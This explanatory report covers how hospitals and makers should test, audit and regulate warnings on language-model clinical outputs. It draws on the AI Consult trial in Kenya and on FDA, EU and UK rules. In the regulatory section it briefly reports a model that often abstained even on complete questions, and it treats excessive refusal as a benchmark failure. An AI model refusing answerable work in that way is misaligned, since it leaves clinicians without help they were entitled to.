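Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, although its raw failure rate was slightly higher. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians. The two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics, and one clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult but 9% of those without. If failures were more common in clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would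 make AI Consult look worse than it was. The confidence interval includes 1, which means no effect, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't measure positive predictive value, because advice to check a child's breathing rate can be appropriate even if the clinician's diagnosis and treatment were right.

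Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of the cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel judged their response justified in 28.4%. Even if every refusal was unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed the advice at least in part. Counting partial compliance as success would therefore hide many unjustified responses.

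The audit of AI Consult's first version found that clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers counted. A second look at the cases rated as major safety concerns found that most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having adopted harmful advice.

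### Why better decisions did not show in outcomes

Physicians in the trial rated 2,000 sets of notes, and those written with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis and for treatment. Patients did no better, and the simplest explanation is that most would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

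The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but expecting so large an effect was optimistic. If treatment errors cause half of all failures and AI Consult prevents 13% of those errors, failures would fall from 2% to 1.87%. A trial would need about 350,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more after allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, says that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

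Weak uptake probably contributed. Clinicians in the trial had no added incentives to follow the advice, and in the first study AI Consult had little effect on treatment until Penda began coaching clinicians. Also, some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the months before the trial and remembered what they had learned.

Decisions may also have improved less than the notes did. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this directly in Nigeria. Physicians who read the notes afterwards rated plans made with a language model's help more highly, but physicians on site observed little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The Kenyan trial provides some similar evidence. Among feverish patients, 42% received correct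 antibiotic treatment with AI Consult and 46% without it, and new diagnoses of high blood pressure were no more common with it. These groups were small, so the results do not rule out better decisions elsewhere.

Measuring treatment failure may even miss some improvements in care. In the first study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate medication. If patients come back because they expected an antibiotic and didn't get one, better prescribing could increase return visits.

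A hospital that tests warnings about draft notes is unlikely to have enough patients to detect an effect on deaths or readmissions. It should instead measure whether errors remain in the signed note and, for a sample of visits, check the note against what happened to the patient.

### Running the warnings silently first

A hospital should begin with silent running. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, this can test accuracy on new cases, reliability and response time, but cannot directly show whether workload or clinical decisions change. At Penda, silent running at full volume would probably have revealed that the software slowed down when many clinicians used it, but could not have revealed the loop of pop-ups, which began only when a clinician acknowledged an alert.

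The results of a silent trial can also guide the system's settings. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers ran an AI system silently, then used the findings to configure it and prepare its safety documents. A hospital can likewise save the raw score for every output and calculate how many warnings each threshold would have produced. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after its release, notes that reporting of silent trials varies widely and that formal guidance is lacking.

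Hiding warnings from clinicians during a test raises an ethical problem. In Penda's first study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the control group. AI Consult had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. A hospital should decide in advance whether someone will review the most serious hidden warnings each day and contact the clinician. Contacting clinicians would slightly weaken the comparison between groups, but only a few cases should need it. The argument against intervening is that nobody yet knows whether the warnings are accurate, and inaccurate ones could also do harm.

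### Releasing them in stages

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends following silent running with a small study of how clinicians use the system, then a randomised trial, then continued monitoring. For a hospital introducing warnings, a practical version would have three steps:

1. Show the warnings to a few clinicians for a few weeks and watch them work. This is when faults like the pop-up loop should appear.
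2. Show them to a randomly chosen half of clinicians and keep running them silently for the rest.
3. Extend them to everyone if the first group leaves fewer errors in signed notes and misses no more of the errors that the software does not flag.

Colleagues talk to each other, so the benefits can spread to the control group. One clinician at Penda reported a "ripple effect on non users of AI". Assigning whole clinics or wards to the same group would reduce this spread but require a larger study. The hospital should also log which warnings appeared on whose screen. In the trial, a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to some clinicians in the control group.

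### How many outputs to review

Once the warnings are live, experts need to review a random sample of flagged outputs to estimate the positive predictive value, and a random sample of unflagged ones to look for missed errors. For a share p that the hospital wants to know to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number to review is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If about 40% of warnings point to a real error, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.0025, or 369 warnings, to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the software flags 5% of outputs, it will take about 7,400 outputs to produce that many warnings.

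Missed errors should be rarer, so it is more useful to calculate an upper limit on their rate. If 1% of unflagged outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hospital that reviews 300 unflagged outputs and finds no errors can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

| Aim | Outputs to review |
|---|---|
| Positive predictive value near 40%, within 10 points | 93 flagged |
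| Positive predictive value near 40%, within 5 points | 369 flagged |
| Missed errors below 1%, if reviewers find none | 300 unflagged |
| Missed errors below 1%, if reviewers find one | About 475 unflagged |
| Missed errors below 1%, if reviewers find two | About 630 unflagged |

The hospital should set the sample size before the review starts, because extending the review each time an error turns up makes a reassuring result too easy to get.

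Estimating sensitivity requires samples of both flagged and unflagged outputs. Suppose the software handles 10,000 outputs a month and flags 500, of which 200 are wrong. If at most 1% of the other 9,500 are wrong, it misses up to 95 errors, so its sensitivity is at least 200 of 295, or 68%. Even with an error rate of only 1% among unflagged outputs, the software could be missing almost a third of all errors.

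These numbers hold only if reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only 20%, as individual readers did in Cecil and Freedman's test of chatbot responses, finding no errors in 300 outputs shows only that the true rate is below about 5%. Using two reviewers per output would help, and so would asking them to check each statement against the record.

Outputs from the same clinician or clinic also tend to be similar, so each adds less information than an independent one would. The researchers who audited AI Consult's first version doubled their sample to allow for this. Estimating a rate of 2% to within 1 percentage point takes about 750 independent cases, so they drew 1,500. The same doubling would raise the sample sizes of 369 and 300 to 738 and 600.

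The choice of reviewers can matter more than the sample size. Penda's own quality team had earlier reviewed 100 answers from the first version and found none unsafe. The later panel of 30 physicians reviewed 1,469 answers and found harmful advice in 7.8%. At that rate, the chance of 100 safe answers in a row is about 1 in 3,000, so the two reviews almost certainly differed in their standards or in the answers they covered. Within the panel, one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. The researchers had trained the panel for half a day and compared its scores on 30 records with answers that four physicians had agreed on. A hospital could repeat that comparison with the same 30 records every few months to check whether its reviewers' standards are shifting.

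### Rechecking after a model update

The first study at Penda used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI, while the trial used the May 2025 release. When examples in a prompt set the threshold, a new model may apply them more strictly or more leniently, which can change the number of red alerts even if the settings stay the same. A numerical threshold has a similar weakness unless the hospital recalibrates the scores.

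A hospital should treat every new version of a warning check as untested. It can keep a set of past outputs with reference labels and run the new version on them before release. If it has no labels, experts can compare the old and new versions by reviewing only the outputs on which they disagree. For example, if the old version flags 100 of 2,000 saved outputs, the new one flags 160, and both flag 80 of the same outputs, experts need to review the 100 outputs that only one version flagged.

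| | Number | Real errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the new version | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Flagged only by the old version | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Change with the new version | +60 | +8 | +52 |

After reviewing 100 outputs, the hospital knows that the new version catches 8 more errors but raises 52 more false alarms. It can then decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile or whether to change the threshold. If the results are acceptable, it should run the new version silently beside the old one on live cases, since saved outputs may not resemble current ones.

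This shortcut works when only the check has changed. If the hospital replaces the model that writes the notes, the old drafts are no longer representative, so experts have to label new ones. The hospital should require its supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available during the comparison.

Performance can also drift without an update, for example when a flu season changes the mix of patients or doctors start using a new note template. Counting warnings is a simple way to notice. If the software normally flags 5% of 1,000 outputs a week, chance alone will usually keep the count between about 36 and 64, so the hospital should investigate a week with 80. But the count can stay the same while accuracy falls, so the hospital also needs regular audits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* recommends planning for this as health services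 do for new drugs, whose side effects they monitor long after approval.

### How acting on warnings distorts later data

When a warning leads a clinician to correct an error, the signed note no longer contains that error. Suppose the software flags 100 statements, 40 of them wrong, and clinicians correct 30 before signing. An audit of the signed notes would find only 10 errors among the flagged statements and put the positive predictive value at 10% instead of 40%. If a developer then retrains the software on the signed notes, the 30 warnings that led to corrections will count as false alarms, and the software may stop flagging similar errors.

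Researchers should save each draft as it was when the warning appeared, along with the warning, the software version and the clinician's changes. Experts should then label the saved draft without treating every change as proof of an error, since many edits are only stylistic.

A warning tool can also appear to get worse because clinicians learn from it. Suppose clinicians make errors in 100 of every 1,000 visits, and a tool like AI Consult flags 80% of those visits and 10% of the others. It produces 80 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 47%. If the tool teaches clinicians to avoid half of their errors, it then produces 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms, and the value falls to 30%. The hospital might wrongly conclude that the software had deteriorated. The warning threshold may still need to change, because clinicians now see more than two false alarms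 for each correct warning.

A control group can show these effects. At Penda, for example, the share of first checks that were red fell only among clinicians who saw the alerts. Once every clinician gets the warnings, there is no control group left to compare. A hospital could preserve some of the comparison by hiding a small random share of minor warnings, perhaps 5%, and having experts review those outputs soon afterwards. Hiding a warning about a possible allergy or overdose would be hard to justify, so for severe errors the hospital has to rely on the saved drafts.

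## Meeting regulators' expectations

A company that sells a warning system also has to satisfy regulators. Laws are binding, while guidance explains how an agency interprets the law and allows companies to comply in other ways. Discussion papers only invite comments. None of the main American, European or British texts explicitly requires a language model to show a confidence score beside each answer, but several affect how a company should handle uncertainty.

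### When American law exempts decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software meant for diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets all four of its criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued with minor corrections on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets those criteria.

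| Criterion | What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Avoid analysing medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns from monitors | Measuring a nodule on a CT scan |
| Information | Display, analyse or print medical information | Using genetic variants with no established relevance |
| Recommendation | Support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it | Advising a patient directly |
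| Independent review | Let the professional review the basis for the advice, so that she does not rely primarily on it | Raising a stroke alarm |

The same kind of measurement can meet or fail the inputs criterion depending on how often it is taken. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but continuous glucose monitor readings form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device.

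Software can meet the recommendation criterion if it offers a list of options, but not if it gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA could withdraw this policy without Congress, because the law contains no such exemption. The policy is still sensible because it gives makers less reason to pad one good answer into a list. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses followed wrong advice much more often than those who saw one.

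### Showing what is known and unknown

For software to meet the independent-review criterion, FDA recommends that its makers state its purpose and intended users, identify the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated it. FDA also recommends that the output give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

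In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease and indicates whether the record lacked any expected information. In another, software uses daily step counts to suggest follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease. It points out measurements that vary a lot and days without data.

These notices concern the evidence behind the advice, not the probability that the advice is wrong, so a maker could follow the recommendation without computing a confidence estimate. Showing only "62% confident" would not be enough, because it doesn't help the clinician review the basis for the answer.

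The FDA also advises makers to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. If 12 of a model's 40 input fields are blank, but only one of the blanks affects the dose, the software should show that one and put the other 11 behind a link.

Functions meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions do not meet the independent-review criterion. FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases when clinicians have to act urgently. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the agency no longer considers time pressure under the recommendation criterion but still considers it under independent review.

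### An antibiotic suggestion and a deterioration alert

Suppose software suggests an antibiotic for a patient with a urinary infection and adds, "No kidney function on file. The dose may need to be lower." In a similar FDA example, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. FDA would not enforce the device rules against the software in its example, as long as only one option is appropriate and the other criteria are met.

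The note about kidney function tells clinicians about the kind of unknown that FDA wants them to see, but the note alone does not qualify the software for the exemption. One of FDA's counterexamples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and disclosed its purpose, intended users and overall performance. FDA still counts it as a device because the maker did not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the development and validation data, or the variables that most influenced each recommendation.

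This standard may be hard for language models to meet. A company that builds its product on another developer's model may know little about the training data, and a model that answers without retrieving sources cannot reliably show where a recommendation came from. A product that retrieves a dated guideline, quotes the relevant passage and lists the patient facts it used has a much stronger case for meeting the standard. FDA allows other approaches as long as the clinician can review the basis for the advice.

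Software that gives an immediate warning of deterioration is easier to classify. FDA's examples include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts a clinician when a patient is getting worse. This software is a device because it analyses a pattern, gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision. It would still be a device if it showed missing readings or a confidence score.

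Urgency can turn otherwise identical software into a device. FDA would not enforce the rules against a tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It would still focus its oversight on the same tool if the tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours. By the same reasoning, the antibiotic software would probably lose its favourable treatment if the patient had suspected sepsis and needed the first dose immediately.

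Software that checks draft notes is harder to classify. FDA's non-device examples include software that gathers care instructions and medication needs to help clinicians prepare discharge papers. A check that compares the word "warfarin" with the medication list seems no more intrusive, so it is probably outside device regulation too. But *Assessments related to medical equipment with generative AI conducted by FDA*, a page from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), reports that FDA has illustrated the danger of hallucination with a device that summarizes a consultation and adds a diagnosis nobody discussed.

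### What FDA is considering for generative devices

If software is a device, its maker may have to show FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. A product that contains a language model can meet this requirement. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for the medical decisions, under a clinician's supervision.

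*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft, contains FDA's recommendations for AI devices in general. Its appendices cover usability evaluation and include an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how it performs. FDA marked the draft "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would be guidance, so it could recommend a confidence display but not require one.

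FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate regulatory expectations. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed only years later.

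The paper proposes to judge risk by what the software does, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. A line such as "AI may be inaccurate" presumably wouldn't either. A warning that stops a clinician from giving the wrong dose might reduce the harm, but the maker would have to prove that it does.

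FDA lists hallucination among the risks and suggests testing devices in roughly the way that medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. Makers would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through benchmarks. Innolitics lists ten elements that these could cover, several of which bear directly on warnings:

| Element | What would count against the device |
|---|---|
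| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Scope and boundaries | Answering outside its scope, or refusing too often |
| Recognising emergencies | Sending too few patients for urgent care, or too many |
| Reliability | Inconsistent answers when someone repeats or rewords a question |

This is the most direct interest regulators have shown in uncertainty so far. Counting excessive refusal as a failure matters because a maker could otherwise eliminate false confidence by building a model that rarely answers. Qwen2.5-7B, which often abstained even on complete questions, would do badly on that element.

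The FDA also suggests that whoever grades the answers, whether a person or another language model, should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. This would rule out relying on an OpenAI model's ratings of AI Consult, which runs on an OpenAI model.

After the benchmarks, makers would confirm the device's performance in realistic conditions. Options range from testing it on past cases, or running it silently so that clinicians don't see its output, to a prospective trial, which FDA would not require for every device. Where a question has no single right answer, makers could compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice".

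### Trading evidence before launch for monitoring afterwards

FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch covers one version of a model in one population and can cost enough to bankrupt a company, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics helps companies obtain FDA clearance and has promoted the idea since 2024, so it has an interest in the outcome.

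The argument is right about rare failures but leaves out who bears the risk while outputs are reviewed after launch. If a maker finds no dangerous errors in 300 outputs before launch, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Reviewing another 3,000 after launch without finding one would lower that limit to about 0.1%. But if the rate is 1%, those 3,000 outputs would contain about 30 dangerous errors, and clinicians may act on them before reviewers find them.

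Silent running avoids most of this, because the maker can review thousands of real outputs before any of them affects a patient. The FDA could reasonably accept monitoring in place of a large trial, but only after enough silent running to rule out common dangerous errors.

Monitoring is harder when the device maker doesn't control the model. FDA proposes letting model developers voluntarily send it confidential files on matters such as training data, known failures and plans for updates. Device makers could then refer to these files in their applications. This would help FDA's reviewers, but it would not give a maker the token probabilities or activations it needs to build a better signal. Makers would also still have to show that their own devices are safe.

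### How industry and clinicians replied

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that more than 500 comments arrived. The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight in its press release, *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing for general "competency". The Chamber, a business federation, would rather have makers test each intended task and report where the system is reliable, where it is not and "what uncertainties remain". This is closer to FDA's approach than it sounds, since FDA would choose the benchmarks according to a device's intended use. The reporting the Chamber proposes would suit warnings well, because a maker that knows its model is unreliable on children's doses could warn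 about those answers even when the model's confidence is high.

The Chamber also worries that a grid of risk levels would create abrupt jumps in what FDA expects and lead makers to design their products around the boundaries. The exemption for decision support already has this problem. To stay outside device regulation, a maker could describe an urgent alert as routine advice, and clinicians would then get the same alert with less evidence behind it.

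### Disclosure rules for record systems

A different set of federal rules covers electronic record systems. Hospitals need government-certified records software for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, companies seeking that certification have had to meet a rule on predictive decision support, known as HTI-1. It requires them to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, known risks, training data, and measures of validity and fairness.

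This binds certified companies, but it concerns the model as a whole. A doctor could learn that a tool had an AUROC of 0.82 in testing, but not whether the answer on her screen is doubtful. In December 2025, the health department proposed another rule, HTI-5, which would remove these "model card" requirements as part of a broad reduction in certification criteria.

### The European Union

Two European laws can apply to the same software. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and it puts most such software in a class that an independent body must assess before sale. The AI Act of 2024 treats AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk, which makes them subject to three articles relevant to warnings.

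| Article | What the maker must do | How a warning could help |
|---|---|---|
| 13, information for users | Supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | Explain what a flag means and how often flagged answers are wrong |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output | Show which answers need checking |
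| 15, accuracy | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions | Report errors with and without the warnings |

None of these articles mentions a confidence score for each answer. A maker might comply by training users and linking every statement to its source. But a language model's wrong answers often look like its right ones, so the maker may find it hard to show that a busy doctor can oversee the system effectively without some signal of what to check. Of the provisions in these laws, Article 14 therefore comes closest to requiring such a signal.

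The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks through safe design first, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on safety information for users. If a manufacturer can prevent errors by copying allergies straight from the record, it should do that rather than let the model write them and attach a warning. Withholding a doubtful dose would probably count as a protective measure, while a general caution in the instructions is only safety information.

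The Regulation also requires software to perform repeatably. This could be a problem for tools like the Epic summariser, whose summaries often changed in meaning when researchers regenerated them.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act would apply these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where Articles 13 to 15 would no longer apply to them directly.

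### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Great Britain regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate language models by two decades, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The British regulations allow manufacturers to certify much decision support software themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which enforces the rules, plans to move more software into classes that need outside assessment. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

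NHS England seems to take a stricter view of draft notes than the FDA does. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England advises that products that use generative AI to summarise a consultation are likely to be medical devices. A company selling the same scribe in both countries could therefore need to register it as a device in Britain but not in the United States.

In England, health software is also subject to two mandatory safety standards: DCB0129 for its makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a log of possible hazards and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither requires an uncertainty signal, but if a maker lists "clinician accepts an invented medication" as a hazard and a warning as the remedy, the maker needs evidence that the warning works. This seems a good way to regulate warnings, because it ties each one to a particular harm.

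### Which texts call for a signal

| Text | Force | Signal about a particular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cures Act | Law | Not required, but the clinician must be able to review the basis for the advice |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Guidance | Recommends showing missing or unexpected inputs |
| FDA discussion paper | Discussion only | Suggests testing for false confidence and excessive refusal |
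| HTI-1 | Binding on certified record systems | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties that start later | Not named, but may be needed for effective oversight |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Law | Not named, and cannot replace safer design |
| British device rules and NHS standards | Law and mandatory standards | Not named, but makers must control known hazards |

Makers should check the current status of HTI-5, the European postponement and FDA's 2025 draft before designing a product around this table, since each could change the answer. FDA also issued new human-factors guidance in May 2026 that is relevant to how makers test displays.

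The evidence a maker needs depends on what it claims for the warning:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clinicians can review the basis for the advice | A usability test in which they identify the source and any missing input |
| The signal finds errors | Sensitivity and positive predictive value for the finished product, on cases like those it will meet |
| The warning improves decisions | A comparison with and without it, reporting how often clinicians follow right and wrong advice |
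| It still works after an update | The same tests on the new version |

FDA notes that some makers may need usability testing even to show that their software qualifies for the exemption. Such tests are often small. In its 2016 human-factors guidance, the agency recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users for a final validation test. If one doctor in ten would misread "No kidney function on file" as "kidney function normal", a test with 15 doctors has a 79% chance of including at least one who does. If one in twenty would misread it, the chance is 54%. A maker whose warnings concern potentially fatal doses should therefore test more people than the minimum.

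### Who answers for a flagged error

Some clinicians suspect that warnings protect makers more than patients. If a doctor follows a flagged answer that turns out to be wrong, the maker can point out that it warned her. If she rejects one that was right, the maker can say the decision was hers. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes physicians as in a "no-win" position, accountable for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand.

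The American exemption from device regulation makes this worse. It covers software only if clinicians are not meant to rely primarily on the software's advice. The exemption is based on the assumption that they will use their own judgement, but experiments show that doctors often follow wrong advice.

Makers can also shift responsibility to clinicians through where they set the warning threshold. If 40 of 1,000 answers contained harmful errors, a maker that put a warning on every answer would flag all 40, but only 4% of its warnings would be useful. The maker could claim to have disclosed every mistake, while clinicians would have no realistic way to find them.

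Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. In an earlier consultation, hospitals and medical groups told FDA that manufacturers should monitor AI devices, according to Healthcare Dive.

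Hiding uncertainty doesn't relieve doctors of responsibility. They still sign the note or prescription, but are less likely to catch an error in it. A specific warning can also count against the software's maker, because it records that the software rated the answer as doubtful and displayed it anyway.

Regulators have given makers some reason not to rely on disclaimers. The FDA looks at what an output leads people to do, even when a caution accompanies it. European makers must try to make a design safer before they turn to warnings. A new EU directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and its preamble states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

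The objection is convincing for general disclaimers and for warnings that are nearly always false alarms, but much weaker for a warning such as "No kidney function on file", which a doctor can resolve by looking up one result. It is uncertain how courts will treat the cases in between. Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how FDA's comparison with an average clinician would fit with legal liability for harm.

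A hospital can use its contract with the software's maker to divide responsibility for errors without waiting for the courts. The contract can require the maker to meet a minimum sensitivity and positive predictive value on the hospital's own cases, and to give notice before changing the model or the threshold. The maker would then be responsible for errors that the software should have flagged but didn't, and the hospital for giving clinicians enough time to check what it did flag.
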